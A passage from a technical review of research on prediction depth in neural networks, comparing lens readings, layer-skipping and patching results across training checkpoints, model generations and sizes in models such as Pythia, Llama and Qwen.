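which drops to zero as soon as the correct class leads. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, continues to reward a wider lead. They also compared ordinary training on small random batches with training on the full dataset at every step at a very low learning rate. The task was to tell horses from deer, using VGG16 and 4,096 training images.

| Loss | Batches | Learning rate | Accuracy | Average output margin |
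|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Small | Higher | 87.6% | 16 |
| Cross-entropy | Full dataset | Very low | 86.7% | 11 |
| Zero-margin hinge | Small | Higher | 83.9% | 0.06 |
| Zero-margin hinge | Full dataset | Very low | 69.5% | 0.0002 |

Only the last combination produced a network in which images of the same class did not group together until the final layers, which implies very late prediction depths. So depth depends on how a network is trained as well as on the images. The experiment is weaker evidence that small margins cause late settling, because the margin in the third row is more than 200 times smaller than in the first, yet that network does not show the late grouping. The network in the fourth row is also much less accurate, on a task where guessing would score 50 per cent.

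Late settling can also mean that a network has moved away from a good answer. Some images settled late when held out of the training set but early when included in it. For the 100 most extreme cases in CIFAR10, the neighbour vote at layer 4 of ResNet18 was right 98 per cent of the time, while the full network was right only 25 per cent of the time. The layer 4 vote's advantage would be much smaller on ordinary images.

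### The same comparison in Pythia

Belrose and colleagues repeated the comparison in a language model. They ran multiple-choice questions through 143 evenly spaced checkpoints of Pythia 12B to find the iteration learned for each question. They then computed each question's prediction depth in the final checkpoint, using the tuned lens and, for comparison, the logit lens. They report results for eleven tasks, and the table gives the Spearman correlation between iteration learned and prediction depth for six.

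| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| PiQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 0.660 | 0.620 |
| QQP (whether two questions mean the same) | 0.585 | −0.340 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.577 | 0.500 |
| LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 0.498 | 0.277 |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 0.409 | −0.099 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 0.156 | 0.347 |

With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all eleven tasks, highest on PiQA and lowest on RTE. The two lenses give roughly similar correlations on PiQA and ARC-Easy, so the probe is unlikely to be responsible for those results. On QQP and QNLI, the sign of the correlation depends on the lens, so those results are much less reliable.

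Both measures compare the model's answers with its own final answer, right or wrong, so the correlation between them does not necessarily mean that questions the model took longer to learn also take it longer to answer. On LogiQA, the correlation is about 0.5 even though the model's accuracy is 21.4 per cent, which is worse than guessing among four options. A default preference could produce part of the correlation. If the model leans towards "yes" both early in training and in its early layers, questions that it ends up answering "yes" will tend to score low on both measures. Computing the correlation separately for each answer would show how much of it remains.

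Neither study shows that prediction depth changes during training. Both teams calculated the iteration learned from many points in training but measured depth only in the finished network. A rank correlation stays the same if every depth rises or falls by the same amount, so a correlation of 0.66 is compatible with depths that rose, fell or stayed the same during training. It does suggest that a change in the mix of examples could change the average depth.

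### Common words and recalled facts

In ordinary text, some tokens are much easier to guess than others. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* applies the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as they process Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. In Pythia 6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia more than 75 per cent of the time after the first layer, compared with 33 per cent of the time in the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80 per cent of these early guesses.

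The researchers attribute this to how little context the first layers have brought in. Ten very common tokens make up roughly a quarter of the text, so without context the best guess is one of them. As attention brings in more of the passage, rarer tokens that fit it replace them as the top prediction.

How early a word reaches the top rank in a model's predictions depends on its grammatical role. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. The pattern was similar for the last layer at which a token reached the top rank. But the figure for determiners may be too low, because the tuned lens's default guess in early layers can be a common word such as "the".

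The paper includes two checks on whether the lens itself favours common tokens. The first compared the average probability the lens gave each token with the average probability in the model's final output, and the two matched closely. This is only weak evidence against a bias, because a lens that ignored the hidden state and always returned the average distribution would also pass.

In the second, more informative check, the researchers trained a new lens with the token "the" weighted a thousand times less in the training loss, so it counted about as much as a far rarer token. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers of Pythia 6.9B, so the early preference for it doesn't simply come from its weight in the lens's training. The preference could still come from the lens's learned constant, which this check left in place.

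When Pythia 6.9B correctly recalled three-token answers, the later tokens settled at earlier layers. On average, the first token reached the top rank at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. These averages come from 409, 846 and 924 prompts respectively, so they don't compare exactly the same facts. A large drop still makes sense, because the model has to select an answer to produce the first token, but once it has written "New York", there are few plausible ways to continue.

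Single-token answers appeared at around layer 15, much earlier than the first token of a longer answer. This difference disappeared among wrong answers that were still recalled facts, such as the wrong city. Another pattern mostly remained, in which the later tokens of a longer answer appear at earlier layers than its first token.

The paper's best evidence that doesn't depend on a lens comes from multiple-choice questions. In the lens readings, the valid options (such as A, B, C and D) rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the model chose between them in the second half. To test this, the researchers ran a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and copied the hidden state at the answer position into a run on an A-to-D question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative"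 when they copied it at a late layer. The lens predicted where this switch would happen in three of the four models. It failed for Llama 3 8B because near-misses such as "neutral" or lower-case letters stayed among the top tokens, so the lens readings met the researchers' strict criterion too late.

### Late-settling tokens in written reasoning

Reasoning models show a similar split between easy and hard tokens. Chen and colleagues found that in one response by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, connecting words and stock phrases often settled early, while answers and the tokens after "+" or "=" settled late. The answer "13" settled late when it first appeared but earlier when the model repeated it.

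The researchers then tested whether responses with a larger share of late-settling tokens were more often correct. Across eight model variants and four science and mathematics benchmarks, the correlation averaged 0.687 and was negative in only two of the 32 combinations. Each correlation is based on five points, because the researchers sorted the responses into five groups and compared the groups' average accuracy. Grouping removes much of the variation between individual responses, so the correlation across individual responses is probably much weaker.

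This appears to contradict the result for images, where predictions that settled early were more often correct, but the mix of tokens in a solution could explain the difference. An image classifier makes one prediction per image, while a written solution contains many kinds of tokens. A solution with more calculation and less connecting prose will have a larger share of late-settling tokens even if every kind of token settles at its usual layer. Longer responses were also less accurate in these experiments (an average correlation of −0.594), which would fit this explanation if the extra text was often padding. Comparing only tokens of the same kind, such as those that follow an equals sign, would show whether correct solutions involve later settling.

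The same problem affects comparisons in which each model generates its own text. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* reports logit-lens depths for six open models on nine prompts. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33 per cent in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to 85 per cent in gpt-oss-20B. But the Llama model often repeated itself, and one run of 2,048 tokens contained only 45 distinct tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, so some of the gap may come from differences in the generated text.

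### Do problems with more steps use more layers?

An answer might settle later when a problem has more steps that build on each other, since those steps need successive layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, and Hu and colleagues found no consistent increase in the depth used for harder problems. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, from Microsoft Research, finds some evidence of an increase, using a task with much tighter control over difficulty.

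The task uses short stories about family relations. An invented example is "Anna has a son called Ben. Ben has a sister named Clara. Therefore, Clara is Anna's", which the model should continue with "daughter". This story has two links, or hops. The test stories have between two and ten, with 100 stories of each length. They contain no distracting details, so their difficulty depends mainly on the length of the chain. The answer is always a single token, so the model has to find it without writing out any steps.

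The researchers tested pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 14 billion parameters. They used the logit lens to measure, at each layer, the probability assigned to family words and how often the top token was correct. Family words became readable about two thirds of the way through the network.

In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long chains, though it was poor throughout. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. This is the clearest sign in the pretrained models that harder problems take more layers, but it compares average accuracy curves, not the layer at which each story's answer settled. Accuracy also did not always peak at the last layer. On ten-hop stories, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50 per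 cent accuracy at middle layers and fell to 10 per cent at the last one, perhaps because the prompts did not use the format it was trained to expect.

A second experiment traced when information moved from one word to another. The researchers changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and kept the stories in which this changed the model's answer. They then copied a single hidden state from the original run into the changed run, a technique called activation patching. Let $d$ be the lead of the original answer over the new one, in scores before the softmax. The recovery is

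$$R = \max\left(0,\; \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{changed}}}{d_{\text{original}} - d_{\text{changed}}}\right),$$

so 0 means that the copy had no useful effect and 1 that it fully restored the original lead. When the copy goes in at the changed word, recovery falls once later words have already picked up the information. When it goes in at the last word of the prompt, recovery rises once the information has arrived there.

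In longer stories, the information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer. It also reached the last word earlier on average in stories only about brothers and sisters, but not in stories with more varied relations. The models thus seem to handle longer chains partly by starting sooner. A measure of when the final answer settles could miss this completely, because the models can start sooner without settling on the answer any later.

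### Models trained on the task

The effect was clearer after the researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of these stories. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with LoRA, which here trained small additions to the attention sublayers only. The training loss counted only the answer token. To stop the models from memorising particular families, the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Person1" and shuffled the numbering.

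Models trained with either method could solve new stories of the lengths they had trained on. With LoRA, the logit lens showed answers emerging at similar layers for every chain length. With full fine-tuning, family words became readable at much earlier layers than before training, and accuracy on longer chains rose at later layers than accuracy on shorter ones, especially in the larger models. Patching showed that both kinds of model moved information across more layers for longer chains, starting earlier and finishing later. The fully fine-tuned models used much more of the network for this.

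Full fine-tuning raised perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text above 1,000 in every model, so these networks could no longer model general language. LoRA training on chains of up to ten hops raised it only from 14.2 to 14.5 in GPT-2 XL and from 9.1 to 9.8 in Pythia 2.8B, though the smallest Pythia models deteriorated badly. The LoRA models also handled chains of 11 to 15 hops, while the fully fine-tuned models got worse on these. The researchers suggest that a network already using all its layers for ten hops has none left for longer chains.

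These results are good evidence that a transformer can learn to use more layers for longer problems. They are weaker evidence about general-purpose models, which also need some of those layers for other work, such as assembling words from token fragments.

### How an average can hide the effect

The earlier null results averaged their measures over all the tokens in an answer. Suppose only five of an answer's 100 tokens depend on the difficult part of the problem. If those five settle six layers later on a harder problem, the average rises by only 0.3 layers, too little to show up reliably in a depth reported as a whole layer. A small difference in wording could also cancel that rise. Determiners appear about 15 layers before nouns and verbs, so if the harder problem's answer had two percentage points more determiners and correspondingly fewer nouns, its average would be 0.3 layers lower.

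A written-out chain of thought also spreads the steps of a solution over many forward passes, so no single token needs to settle late, however hard the whole question is. A better average wouldn't fix this. The family stories avoid both problems by requiring a one-token answer.

Averaging probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement over pretrained models, though. The Microsoft researchers also applied the cosine measure from the earlier work to their own stories, including at the last word of the prompt alone. In the pretrained models, the differences between short and long chains were small and inconsistent across families, even with controlled chains and no averaging over an answer. Almost all the fine-tuned models showed a clear difference. The disagreement therefore also depends on what each team measured, and the positive result still comes from a few of the larger models and a single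 kind of puzzle.

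## Does the depth change as a model trains longer?

Depth can change in two ways during training. The correct answer may become readable at an earlier layer, and the last layers may change the output more than they used to. Both can happen to the same prediction, even though they sound like opposites.

Suppose a 24-layer model is choosing between two tokens. At an early checkpoint, the correct token becomes the more likely one at layer 20, with a probability of 55 per cent, and ends at 60 per cent. At a later checkpoint, it becomes the more likely one at layer 16, stays at 55 per cent through layer 22 and then climbs to 90 per cent. By the top-token rule, the prediction settles four layers earlier at the later checkpoint. But the KL divergence between the 55 per cent reading and the final output has grown from less than 0.01 bits to 0.42 bits. If the rule instead requires a divergence below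 0.1 bits, the prediction settles by layer 20 at the first checkpoint and only after layer 22 at the second.

The published evidence divides in much the same way. The main study that finds predictions settling in later layers compares a middle layer's whole output with the final layer's, while the clearest example of predictions settling in earlier layers tracks a single correct answer.

### Why an untrained network seems to settle at once

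Before a model has learned anything, its predictions settle at the first layer by several measures. With random weights, every token gets roughly the same probability at every layer, so the first and last readings are almost identical. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) describes a browser tool that shows logit-lens readings across training checkpoints. In Pythia-70M at step 16, the most probable token had a probability of only about 0.03 per cent. Two distributions that flat have a Jensen–Shannon divergence close to zero, so a threshold of 0.5 is met at layer 1. The half-maximum KL rule may give a later layer, but which one depends on tiny random differences.

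A little later, the model has learned little beyond which tokens are common. Okada and colleagues checked 861 combinations of layer and position at step 64, and in 67 per cent of them the top reading was one of five tokens (the comma, "the", the colon, the line break and "and"). By step 512, the five most frequent readings accounted for 36 per cent. When "the" is the top token at every layer and in the output, the top-token rule gives a depth of 1.

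The cosine between a middle layer's hidden state and the final one is misleading in a different way. Suppose each of L layers adds a vector of the same length in a random direction, and the starting vector is small enough to ignore. Random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so

$$\cos(h_\ell, h_L) \approx \sqrt{\ell / L}.$$

Halfway through the network, the cosine is already about 0.71, even though the layers have computed nothing useful. A plot of depth against training that starts from such a checkpoint will usually rise at first, simply because the model has started making predictions that depend on the text.

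The layers of an untrained network also barely depend on one another. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured this by asking how much a later layer's output changes when an earlier layer is skipped. If $g_i(h)$ is what layer $i$ adds to a hidden state $h$, the part of layer $j$'s contribution that requires layer $i$ is

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h).$$

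They extended the definition to groups of up to six adjacent layers by subtracting everything that smaller groups can account for, then divided the size of the result by the size of the last layer's contribution. In Pythia-1.4B, training raised this ratio from 0.35 to 0.58 for pairs and from 0.02 to 1.23 for groups of six. The ratio can exceed 1 because it is not a share of the layer's contribution. The increase began only after about 2.1 billion tokens, or roughly step 1,000.

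Kim and Lim then deleted the joint component to test whether the model used it. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting the component for groups of three layers multiplied perplexity by 809, while subtracting a random vector of the same size only doubled it. The gap was much smaller in Amber-7B, a model from the LLM360 project, where deleting the component multiplied perplexity by 1.8 and subtracting a random vector multiplied it by 1.05.

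Garcia (2026, *No Free Swap*) found another sign of growing specialisation in Pythia-410M and 1.4B. Copying one layer's weights over another's removes the second layer's function, while swapping two layers keeps both functions but changes their order. The gap between the effects of these two edits on the output grew from the start of training to the end. So the shallow depths measured very early in training reflect layers that have not yet specialised or begun to build on each other's outputs. This makes them a poor baseline for judging whether a working model forms its predictions earlier or later with further training.

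### The early-exit score

The main argument that predictions settle in later layers comes from research on early exit, which saves computation by stopping the forward pass at a middle layer and using that layer's prediction. This preserves the output only if the remaining layers would have changed it little. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) devised a score for how well a model suits early exit.

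At each layer, they apply the unembedding to get a list of scores for the whole vocabulary, $z_\ell$, and compute its cosine with the final list, $z_L$. A linear function $f$ rescales the cosine to lie between 0 and 1. They then combine it with the share of layers that an exit at layer $\ell$ would skip:

$$S_\ell = \frac{z_\ell \cdot z_L}{\|z_\ell\|\,\|z_L\|}, \qquad w_\ell = \frac{L-\ell}{L}, \qquad A_\ell = f(S_\ell)^{\alpha}\, w_\ell^{\,1-\alpha}.$$

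The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much similarity counts relative to speed. The early-exit adaptability score, or EAS, is the average over every layer except the last:

$$\mathrm{EAS} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} A_\ell .$$

For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $f(S) = (S+1)/2$, a cosine of 0.2 at layer 16 of a 32-layer model gives a rescaled similarity of 0.6. The share of layers skipped is 0.5, so the layer scores √0.3, or about 0.55.

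With these settings, the possible scores cover a narrower range than they seem to. A 32-layer model would score about 0.67 if the cosine were 1 at every layer, and about 0.47 if it were 0 at every layer before the last. Lower scores require negative cosines. Qwen2-7B's score of 0.36 fits this, since Wei and colleagues found low or negative cosines through most of its network.

### How the similarity curve bends during training

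Wei and colleagues plotted the similarity between each layer and the last at several checkpoints of Pythia-12B. At early checkpoints, similarity rises with depth in roughly a straight line. Later the curve drops below that line, and by step 143,000 similarity stays low and fairly flat through the middle layers, then rises steeply near the end. They take this to mean that the middle layers have specialised in complex processing and that the critical decisions have moved to the final layers, which would make early exit less reliable as training continues.

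The curve shows that the last layers of the finished model change its internal state a great deal. It is less clear whether they also change its prediction, since the plateau could partly reflect a change of format. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) compared the hidden states of the finished Pythia-12B on exam questions. Layers 4 to 35 resembled one another but differed from both the input and the output, and only layer 36 brought the state back into line with the output. This matches the sharp change that Belrose and colleagues saw at the final layer, so the model could have formed its answer well before layer 36, in a format that the plain unembedding decodes poorly. Training a separate tuned lens at each checkpoint would help show whether the last layers change the prediction or only its format.

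Even when the format is the same, cosine similarity is only a proxy for whether a prediction has settled. Suppose three tokens have scores of 5, 3 and 1 at the last layer and 2, 0 and −2 at a middle layer. The softmax gives them the same probabilities at both layers, because subtracting 3 from every score has no effect, but the cosine between the two lists is only 0.48. The cosine can also be high when the predictions differ. Scores of 10, 9 and 1 have a cosine of 0.99 with scores of 9, 10 and 1, but the top token is different. Wei and colleagues saw a milder version of this in GPT-OSS-20B, where the cosine was high and stable from early on while the set of ten most probable tokens kept changing.

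Skipping a layer and measuring how the output changes tests more directly how much that layer still contributes. In *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) skipped each layer except the first and last, one at a time, and counted how often the top token changed. In six training runs of Pythia-160M, the average rose from 28.99 per cent at step 14,000 to 36.91 per cent at step 143,000, with an increase in every run. It also rose in Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B, and OLMo-2 1B and 13B, but in OLMo-2 7B it fell from 14.57 to 13.11 per cent on general text.

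Part of the rise in Pythia-160M comes from layers making larger changes to the hidden state. The typical contribution of a skipped layer grew from 39 to 59 per cent of the hidden state's size. When Tao and colleagues scaled these changes to the same relative size at both checkpoints, the average effect on the output fell slightly, although it rose for the smallest changes. The later layers therefore did not simply become more sensitive to any change in their input.

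These results give only limited support to the idea that models shift work towards their final layers as they train. Skipping a layer had a larger effect later in training in most models, but the changes were not concentrated in the last third of the layers. On general text, that third accounted for 38 per cent of the total change in Pythia-1.4B but only 8 per cent in SmolLM2. In Pythia-160M, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 11, the two least important layers changed from 5 and 7 to 8 and 9, the opposite of what we would expect if the model came to rely more on late layers. However, the test leaves out the final layer, where Sawmya and colleagues found the sharpest change.

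### Do newer models settle later?

Wei and colleagues also conclude that early exit has become less effective over successive generations of models. Besides the EAS, they ran a test that compared each layer's scores with the final scores, computed in advance, and stopped at the first layer where the two were similar enough. They chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most about five percentage points. The table shows the results on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

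| Model | EAS | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.52 | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.46 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.47 | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.36 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 7.26% | 4.48% |

The scores change in different directions in different model families, so they show no general decline. They fall from Llama 2 to Llama 3 and then stay about level. In the Qwen family they rise with every generation, from 0.36 for Qwen2-7B to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.51 for Qwen3-8B, which is almost the same as Llama2-7B's score. GPT-OSS-20B, a 2025 model, has the highest score, while several other recent models, including Gemma 3 and Ministral 3, score between 0.42 and 0.44. A reader could therefore find a rise or a decline, depending on which models they compare.

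The skipping test supports the claim better, since Llama2-7B skips more than every newer model except GPT-OSS-20B. It also shows that the EAS only loosely tracks what early exit can achieve. Qwen3-8B and Llama2-7B differ by 0.01 on the score, but on MMLU the test skipped 4.69 per cent of the layers in Llama2-7B, 47 times the share in Qwen3-8B. That is still only about one and a half of Llama2-7B's 32 layers. The accuracy limit also lets weak models lose a larger share of their correct answers. Llama2-7B fell from 21 to 17 per cent on GSM8K, losing about a fifth of its correct answers, while Llama4-Scout would lose less than a twentieth from the same four-point drop.

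Newer models differ from older ones in data, architecture and post-training, as well as in how long they trained. Wei and colleagues list 2 trillion training tokens for Llama 2, 7 trillion for Qwen2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. If more tokens alone lowered the score, Llama3-8B would score below Qwen2-7B, but it scores 0.10 higher.

Size is another complication, because larger models usually had higher scores within the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Llama 4 families. The researchers attribute this to redundancy among the added layers and parameters. They also found that standard transformers suited early exit better than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. However, GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, has the highest score in the table.

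### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on examples of good responses, and often then with reinforcement learning, which rewards highly rated outputs. Wei and colleagues found that token scores in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B came to resemble the final scores at later layers than in the base version. They suggest that tuning on final outputs strengthens the last layers' adjustments.

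Other measures give different results. Hu and colleagues found no increase in effective depth in models trained to write long chains of thought. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* found that full fine-tuning on short family stories made family words readable at much earlier layers. The three cases differ in training as much as in measure, so their results don't directly contradict one another.

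The closest evidence on reinforcement learning is about which layers a model needs. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set all the weights in one layer at a time to zero, so that only the residual stream carried the state past that layer. They did this in four versions each of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, an instruction-tuned one, one trained on a stronger model's outputs, and one trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

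The same layers mattered most for mathematics in every version, namely layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. Removing a critical layer cut accuracy by 60 to 80 per cent. On questions that only required recalling a fact, the largest drops were 10 to 30 per cent, and no single layer stood out. (The length of the answers may explain some of this contrast, because a worked solution gives a damaged model many more chances to go wrong.)

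This is good evidence that reinforcement learning did not reorganise these models on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about prediction depth, because a layer can remain indispensable whether the answer becomes readable before or after it. Nepal and colleagues also compared finished models rather than checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run, so they could not have seen a temporary shift. The two models trained with reinforcement learning are small by current standards, and training runs have since grown much longer.

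### An answer that moved one layer earlier

*LensLapse* contains the clearest published case of a correct answer becoming readable earlier. Okada and colleagues ran the six-layer Pythia-70M on the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". The table shows the upper layers' top logit-lens readings at the last position for two checkpoints.

| Layer | Step 8,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Tokyo | Tokyo |
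| 5 | Japan | Tokyo |
| 4 | the | capital |
| 3 | the | business |

At step 8,000, "Tokyo" is the top token only at layer 6, but by step 143,000 it is the top token at layer 5 as well. By the top-token rule, the prediction has moved from layer 6 to layer 5, or from a relative depth of 1 to 0.83. In a six-layer model, this is the smallest shift the measure can detect.

The two checkpoints also make the change look smoother than it was. Okada and colleagues examined 38 checkpoints, and "Tokyo" was the model's top prediction at only ten of them. It first led at step 8,000, lost the lead for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000, and fell to a probability of 3 per cent at step 32,000. At the end of training it led with a probability of just 8.2 per cent. At the other 28 checkpoints, the measured depth is that of some other token, so it doesn't show when the network could recall the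 capital of Japan.

This result comes from one prompt in one very small model, read with the plain logit lens. "Tokyo" may have appeared at layer 5 because that layer had started to retrieve the fact, or because its output had moved closer to the format that the unembedding decodes. The unembedding also changed between the two checkpoints, which can reorder tokens on its own, as in "The keys to the cabinet". A simple first check would be to apply the final unembedding to the layer 5 state from step 8,000. If "Tokyo" already ranked first, at least some of the shift would come from the change in the unembedding.

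### Which layers keep changing

Depth could also shift because some parts of the network go on learning after others have stopped. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared checkpoints of Pythia-410M from step 1 to step 143,000. One of their measures, prompt entropy, describes how widely the hidden states of a prompt's tokens are spread. If the rows of a matrix $Z$ are those hidden states, and $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the eigenvalues of $ZZ^{\top}$ divided by their sum, the entropy is

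$$S = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i .$$

Entropy is low when a layer's states vary along only a few directions. The middle layers changed most, and their entropy fell steadily during training. The earliest layers changed very little after the initial phase. Skean and colleagues connect this stability with detokenization, which early layers could learn quickly.

The skipping experiments of Tao and colleagues seem to conflict with this. In nine of their eleven combinations of model and text type, the first third of the measured layers accounted for the largest share of the change. But those nine come from only three training runs, each tested on general text, mathematics and code, and the pattern was very similar across the three kinds of text. In Pythia-1.4B, the only Pythia model in that comparison, the change was spread fairly evenly. Their first checkpoint also came about a tenth of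 the way through training, by which time the early layers may already have been through their fastest changes. And how much the output depends on a layer can change even if the layer itself doesn't, because everything after it is still changing.

Tao and colleagues also found that the ranking of layers by importance changed slowly. The median rank correlation was 0.906 between neighbouring checkpoints, while correlations between the first and last checkpoints ranged from 0.380 to 0.785. Layers that are important early in training therefore tend to stay important, but the ranking changes too much for a single checkpoint to represent the whole run.

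*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) shows that the roles of different layers can settle late in training. The prompts list facts such as "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob eats the pear", then ask what one of the people eats. In trained models, the hidden state after the question carries the name in earlier layers, then the position of the relevant fact in the list, and finally the answer. To find out what a layer carries, Zhou copied its hidden state from one prompt into another with different names and foods. The state carried a position if the model then answered with the food at that position in the second prompt's list, and an answer if the model gave the food from the first prompt.

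Zhou repeated this on ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, from 5 billion training tokens to the released model. By 42 billion tokens, the model represented questions by the position of the fact, but it answered only about half of them correctly. Layers carrying a position in a form shared across prompts also appeared at that point, but they were missing at 105 billion tokens and again at 3.9 trillion. Layers that carried an answer appeared from 416 billion tokens onward. Only the released model had all the stages in an unbroken sequence.

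This evidence is stronger than a lens reading because changing the state changed what the model wrote. Some layers may still seem to start or stop carrying a position only because of the cut-off. Zhou counted a layer as carrying a position if the edit worked in at least 10 per cent of cases, so a small change in that rate could add or remove a layer. The released model had also been through mid-training, a final stage of training on different data, so the last step towards an orderly sequence may not come from longer training alone.

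Tracking a single layer can be misleading. At layer 16, Zhou used a vector averaged over other prompts to redirect the model to a different fact. The success rate peaked at 50.1 per cent after 210 billion tokens of training, then fell as the layers that carried positions shifted. Someone watching only layer 16 might have concluded that the model was losing the mechanism, when it had moved to other layers.

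### How newly learned examples raise the average

An average depth can rise during training even if every answer the model already knew settles earlier. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly at one checkpoint, and each answer settles at a relative depth of 0.50. After more training, those same answers settle at 0.45. The model has also learned to answer 100 new questions, which settle at 0.80. The average over correct answers is now

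$$\frac{100 \times 0.45 + 100 \times 0.80}{200} = 0.625.$$

The average has risen by 0.125. The old answers, now half the total, lowered it by 0.025, and the new ones raised it by 0.15. Only 17 new questions, rather than 100, would have been enough to hide the improvement by pushing the average back above 0.50.

Newly learned examples probably tend to settle in later layers, since Belrose and colleagues found that examples Pythia 12B learned later in training also tended to settle later. In Pythia-70M, Okada and colleagues found that the correct continuation first became the top prediction at step 1,000 for a line of code, at steps 2,000 and 3,000 for common phrases and grammatical agreement, and at steps 8,000 and 32,000 for facts about capitals and other places. This order is based on only a handful of prompts, but it is consistent with the correlation in Pythia 12B.

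Using the same questions at both checkpoints does not remove the problem. Before the model learned the 100 new answers, it may have answered those questions with a common word such as "the", which settled at a relative depth of 0.10. The average over the 200 questions would then have been 0.30 at the first checkpoint and 0.625 at the second, an even larger rise. The same effect could contribute to the late rise in similarity in Pythia-12B, because the later checkpoints make many predictions that the earlier ones could not.

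A fair comparison would follow only the questions that the model answers correctly at both checkpoints, and report newly learned ones separately. This comparison would leave out the hardest questions. It would also need many facts and many checkpoints, because small models can gain and lose the same answer repeatedly. Pythia-70M ranked "Tokyo" first at ten of its 38 checkpoints, so that question could be used in only 45 of the 703 possible pairs of checkpoints.

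## Does the depth change as models grow larger?

Within a family, larger models usually have more layers, and researchers disagree about which stages of processing use the extra layers. Much of the disagreement arises because they measure different points in the network. In most models studied so far, the switch from building new content to refining the output happens at roughly the same fraction of the network's depth as size increases. There is weaker evidence that a final stage, in which the model converts the answer into a form the unembedding can decode, takes about the same number of layers in small and large models.

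Plotting the layer where a change happens against the number of layers, $L$, gives a straight line with a slope of $r$ if the change stays at a constant relative depth $r$, and a slope of 1 if it stays at a constant distance from the end. These slopes are easy to tell apart for a change halfway through the network (0.5 and 1), but a handful of models isn't enough to distinguish them for a change at 95 per cent of the depth (0.95 and 1).

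### A change halfway through the Llama models

Csordás and colleagues worked mostly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten random GSM8K problems. They measured the size of each layer's contribution relative to the hidden state it was added to, $\|f_\ell\| / \|h_{\ell-1}\|$. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The drop was largest in the attention sublayers. At about the same point, the cosine between the contribution and the hidden state changed from mostly negative to positive.

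Some decline is expected because the norm of the residual stream grows as layers add to it, so a contribution of the same norm makes a smaller relative difference in later layers. That growth would produce a gradual decline, though, not a sudden drop in the middle layers.

The researchers then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed them a great deal, far more than skipping one in the second half did. The second-half layers still affected the next-token distribution about as much as the earlier ones did, but they seem to adjust the output largely independently of one another.

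In a variant of this experiment, the researchers skipped a layer only at positions up to a certain point in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect there, apart from a few at the very top. The model hardly uses what these layers compute about one token when it processes the tokens that follow.

The logit lens showed a change in the same place, near the middle of the network. The KL divergence between the lens's predictions and the final output began to fall there, and the overlap between their five most probable tokens began to rise sharply. On its own, this could reflect a change of format that makes the hidden state easier to decode. The skipping experiments don't use a lens, so their agreement with it is good evidence that the network's processing changes there.

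Contributions also drop near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, which have 32 and 126 layers. About 16 layers follow the drop in the 8B model and about 63 in the 405B model, so the drop does not occur at a fixed number of layers from the end. Its location is approximate, but an error of a few layers would not explain a difference of nearly fifty.

### Four sizes of Qwen2.5

Hu and colleagues quantified the same comparison in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They tested each size in a base version, an instruction-tuned version and a version trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday description), GSM8K and the 2024 AIME. The table shows the relative depths for the instruction-tuned models on HellaSwag, with the number of remaining layers in brackets.

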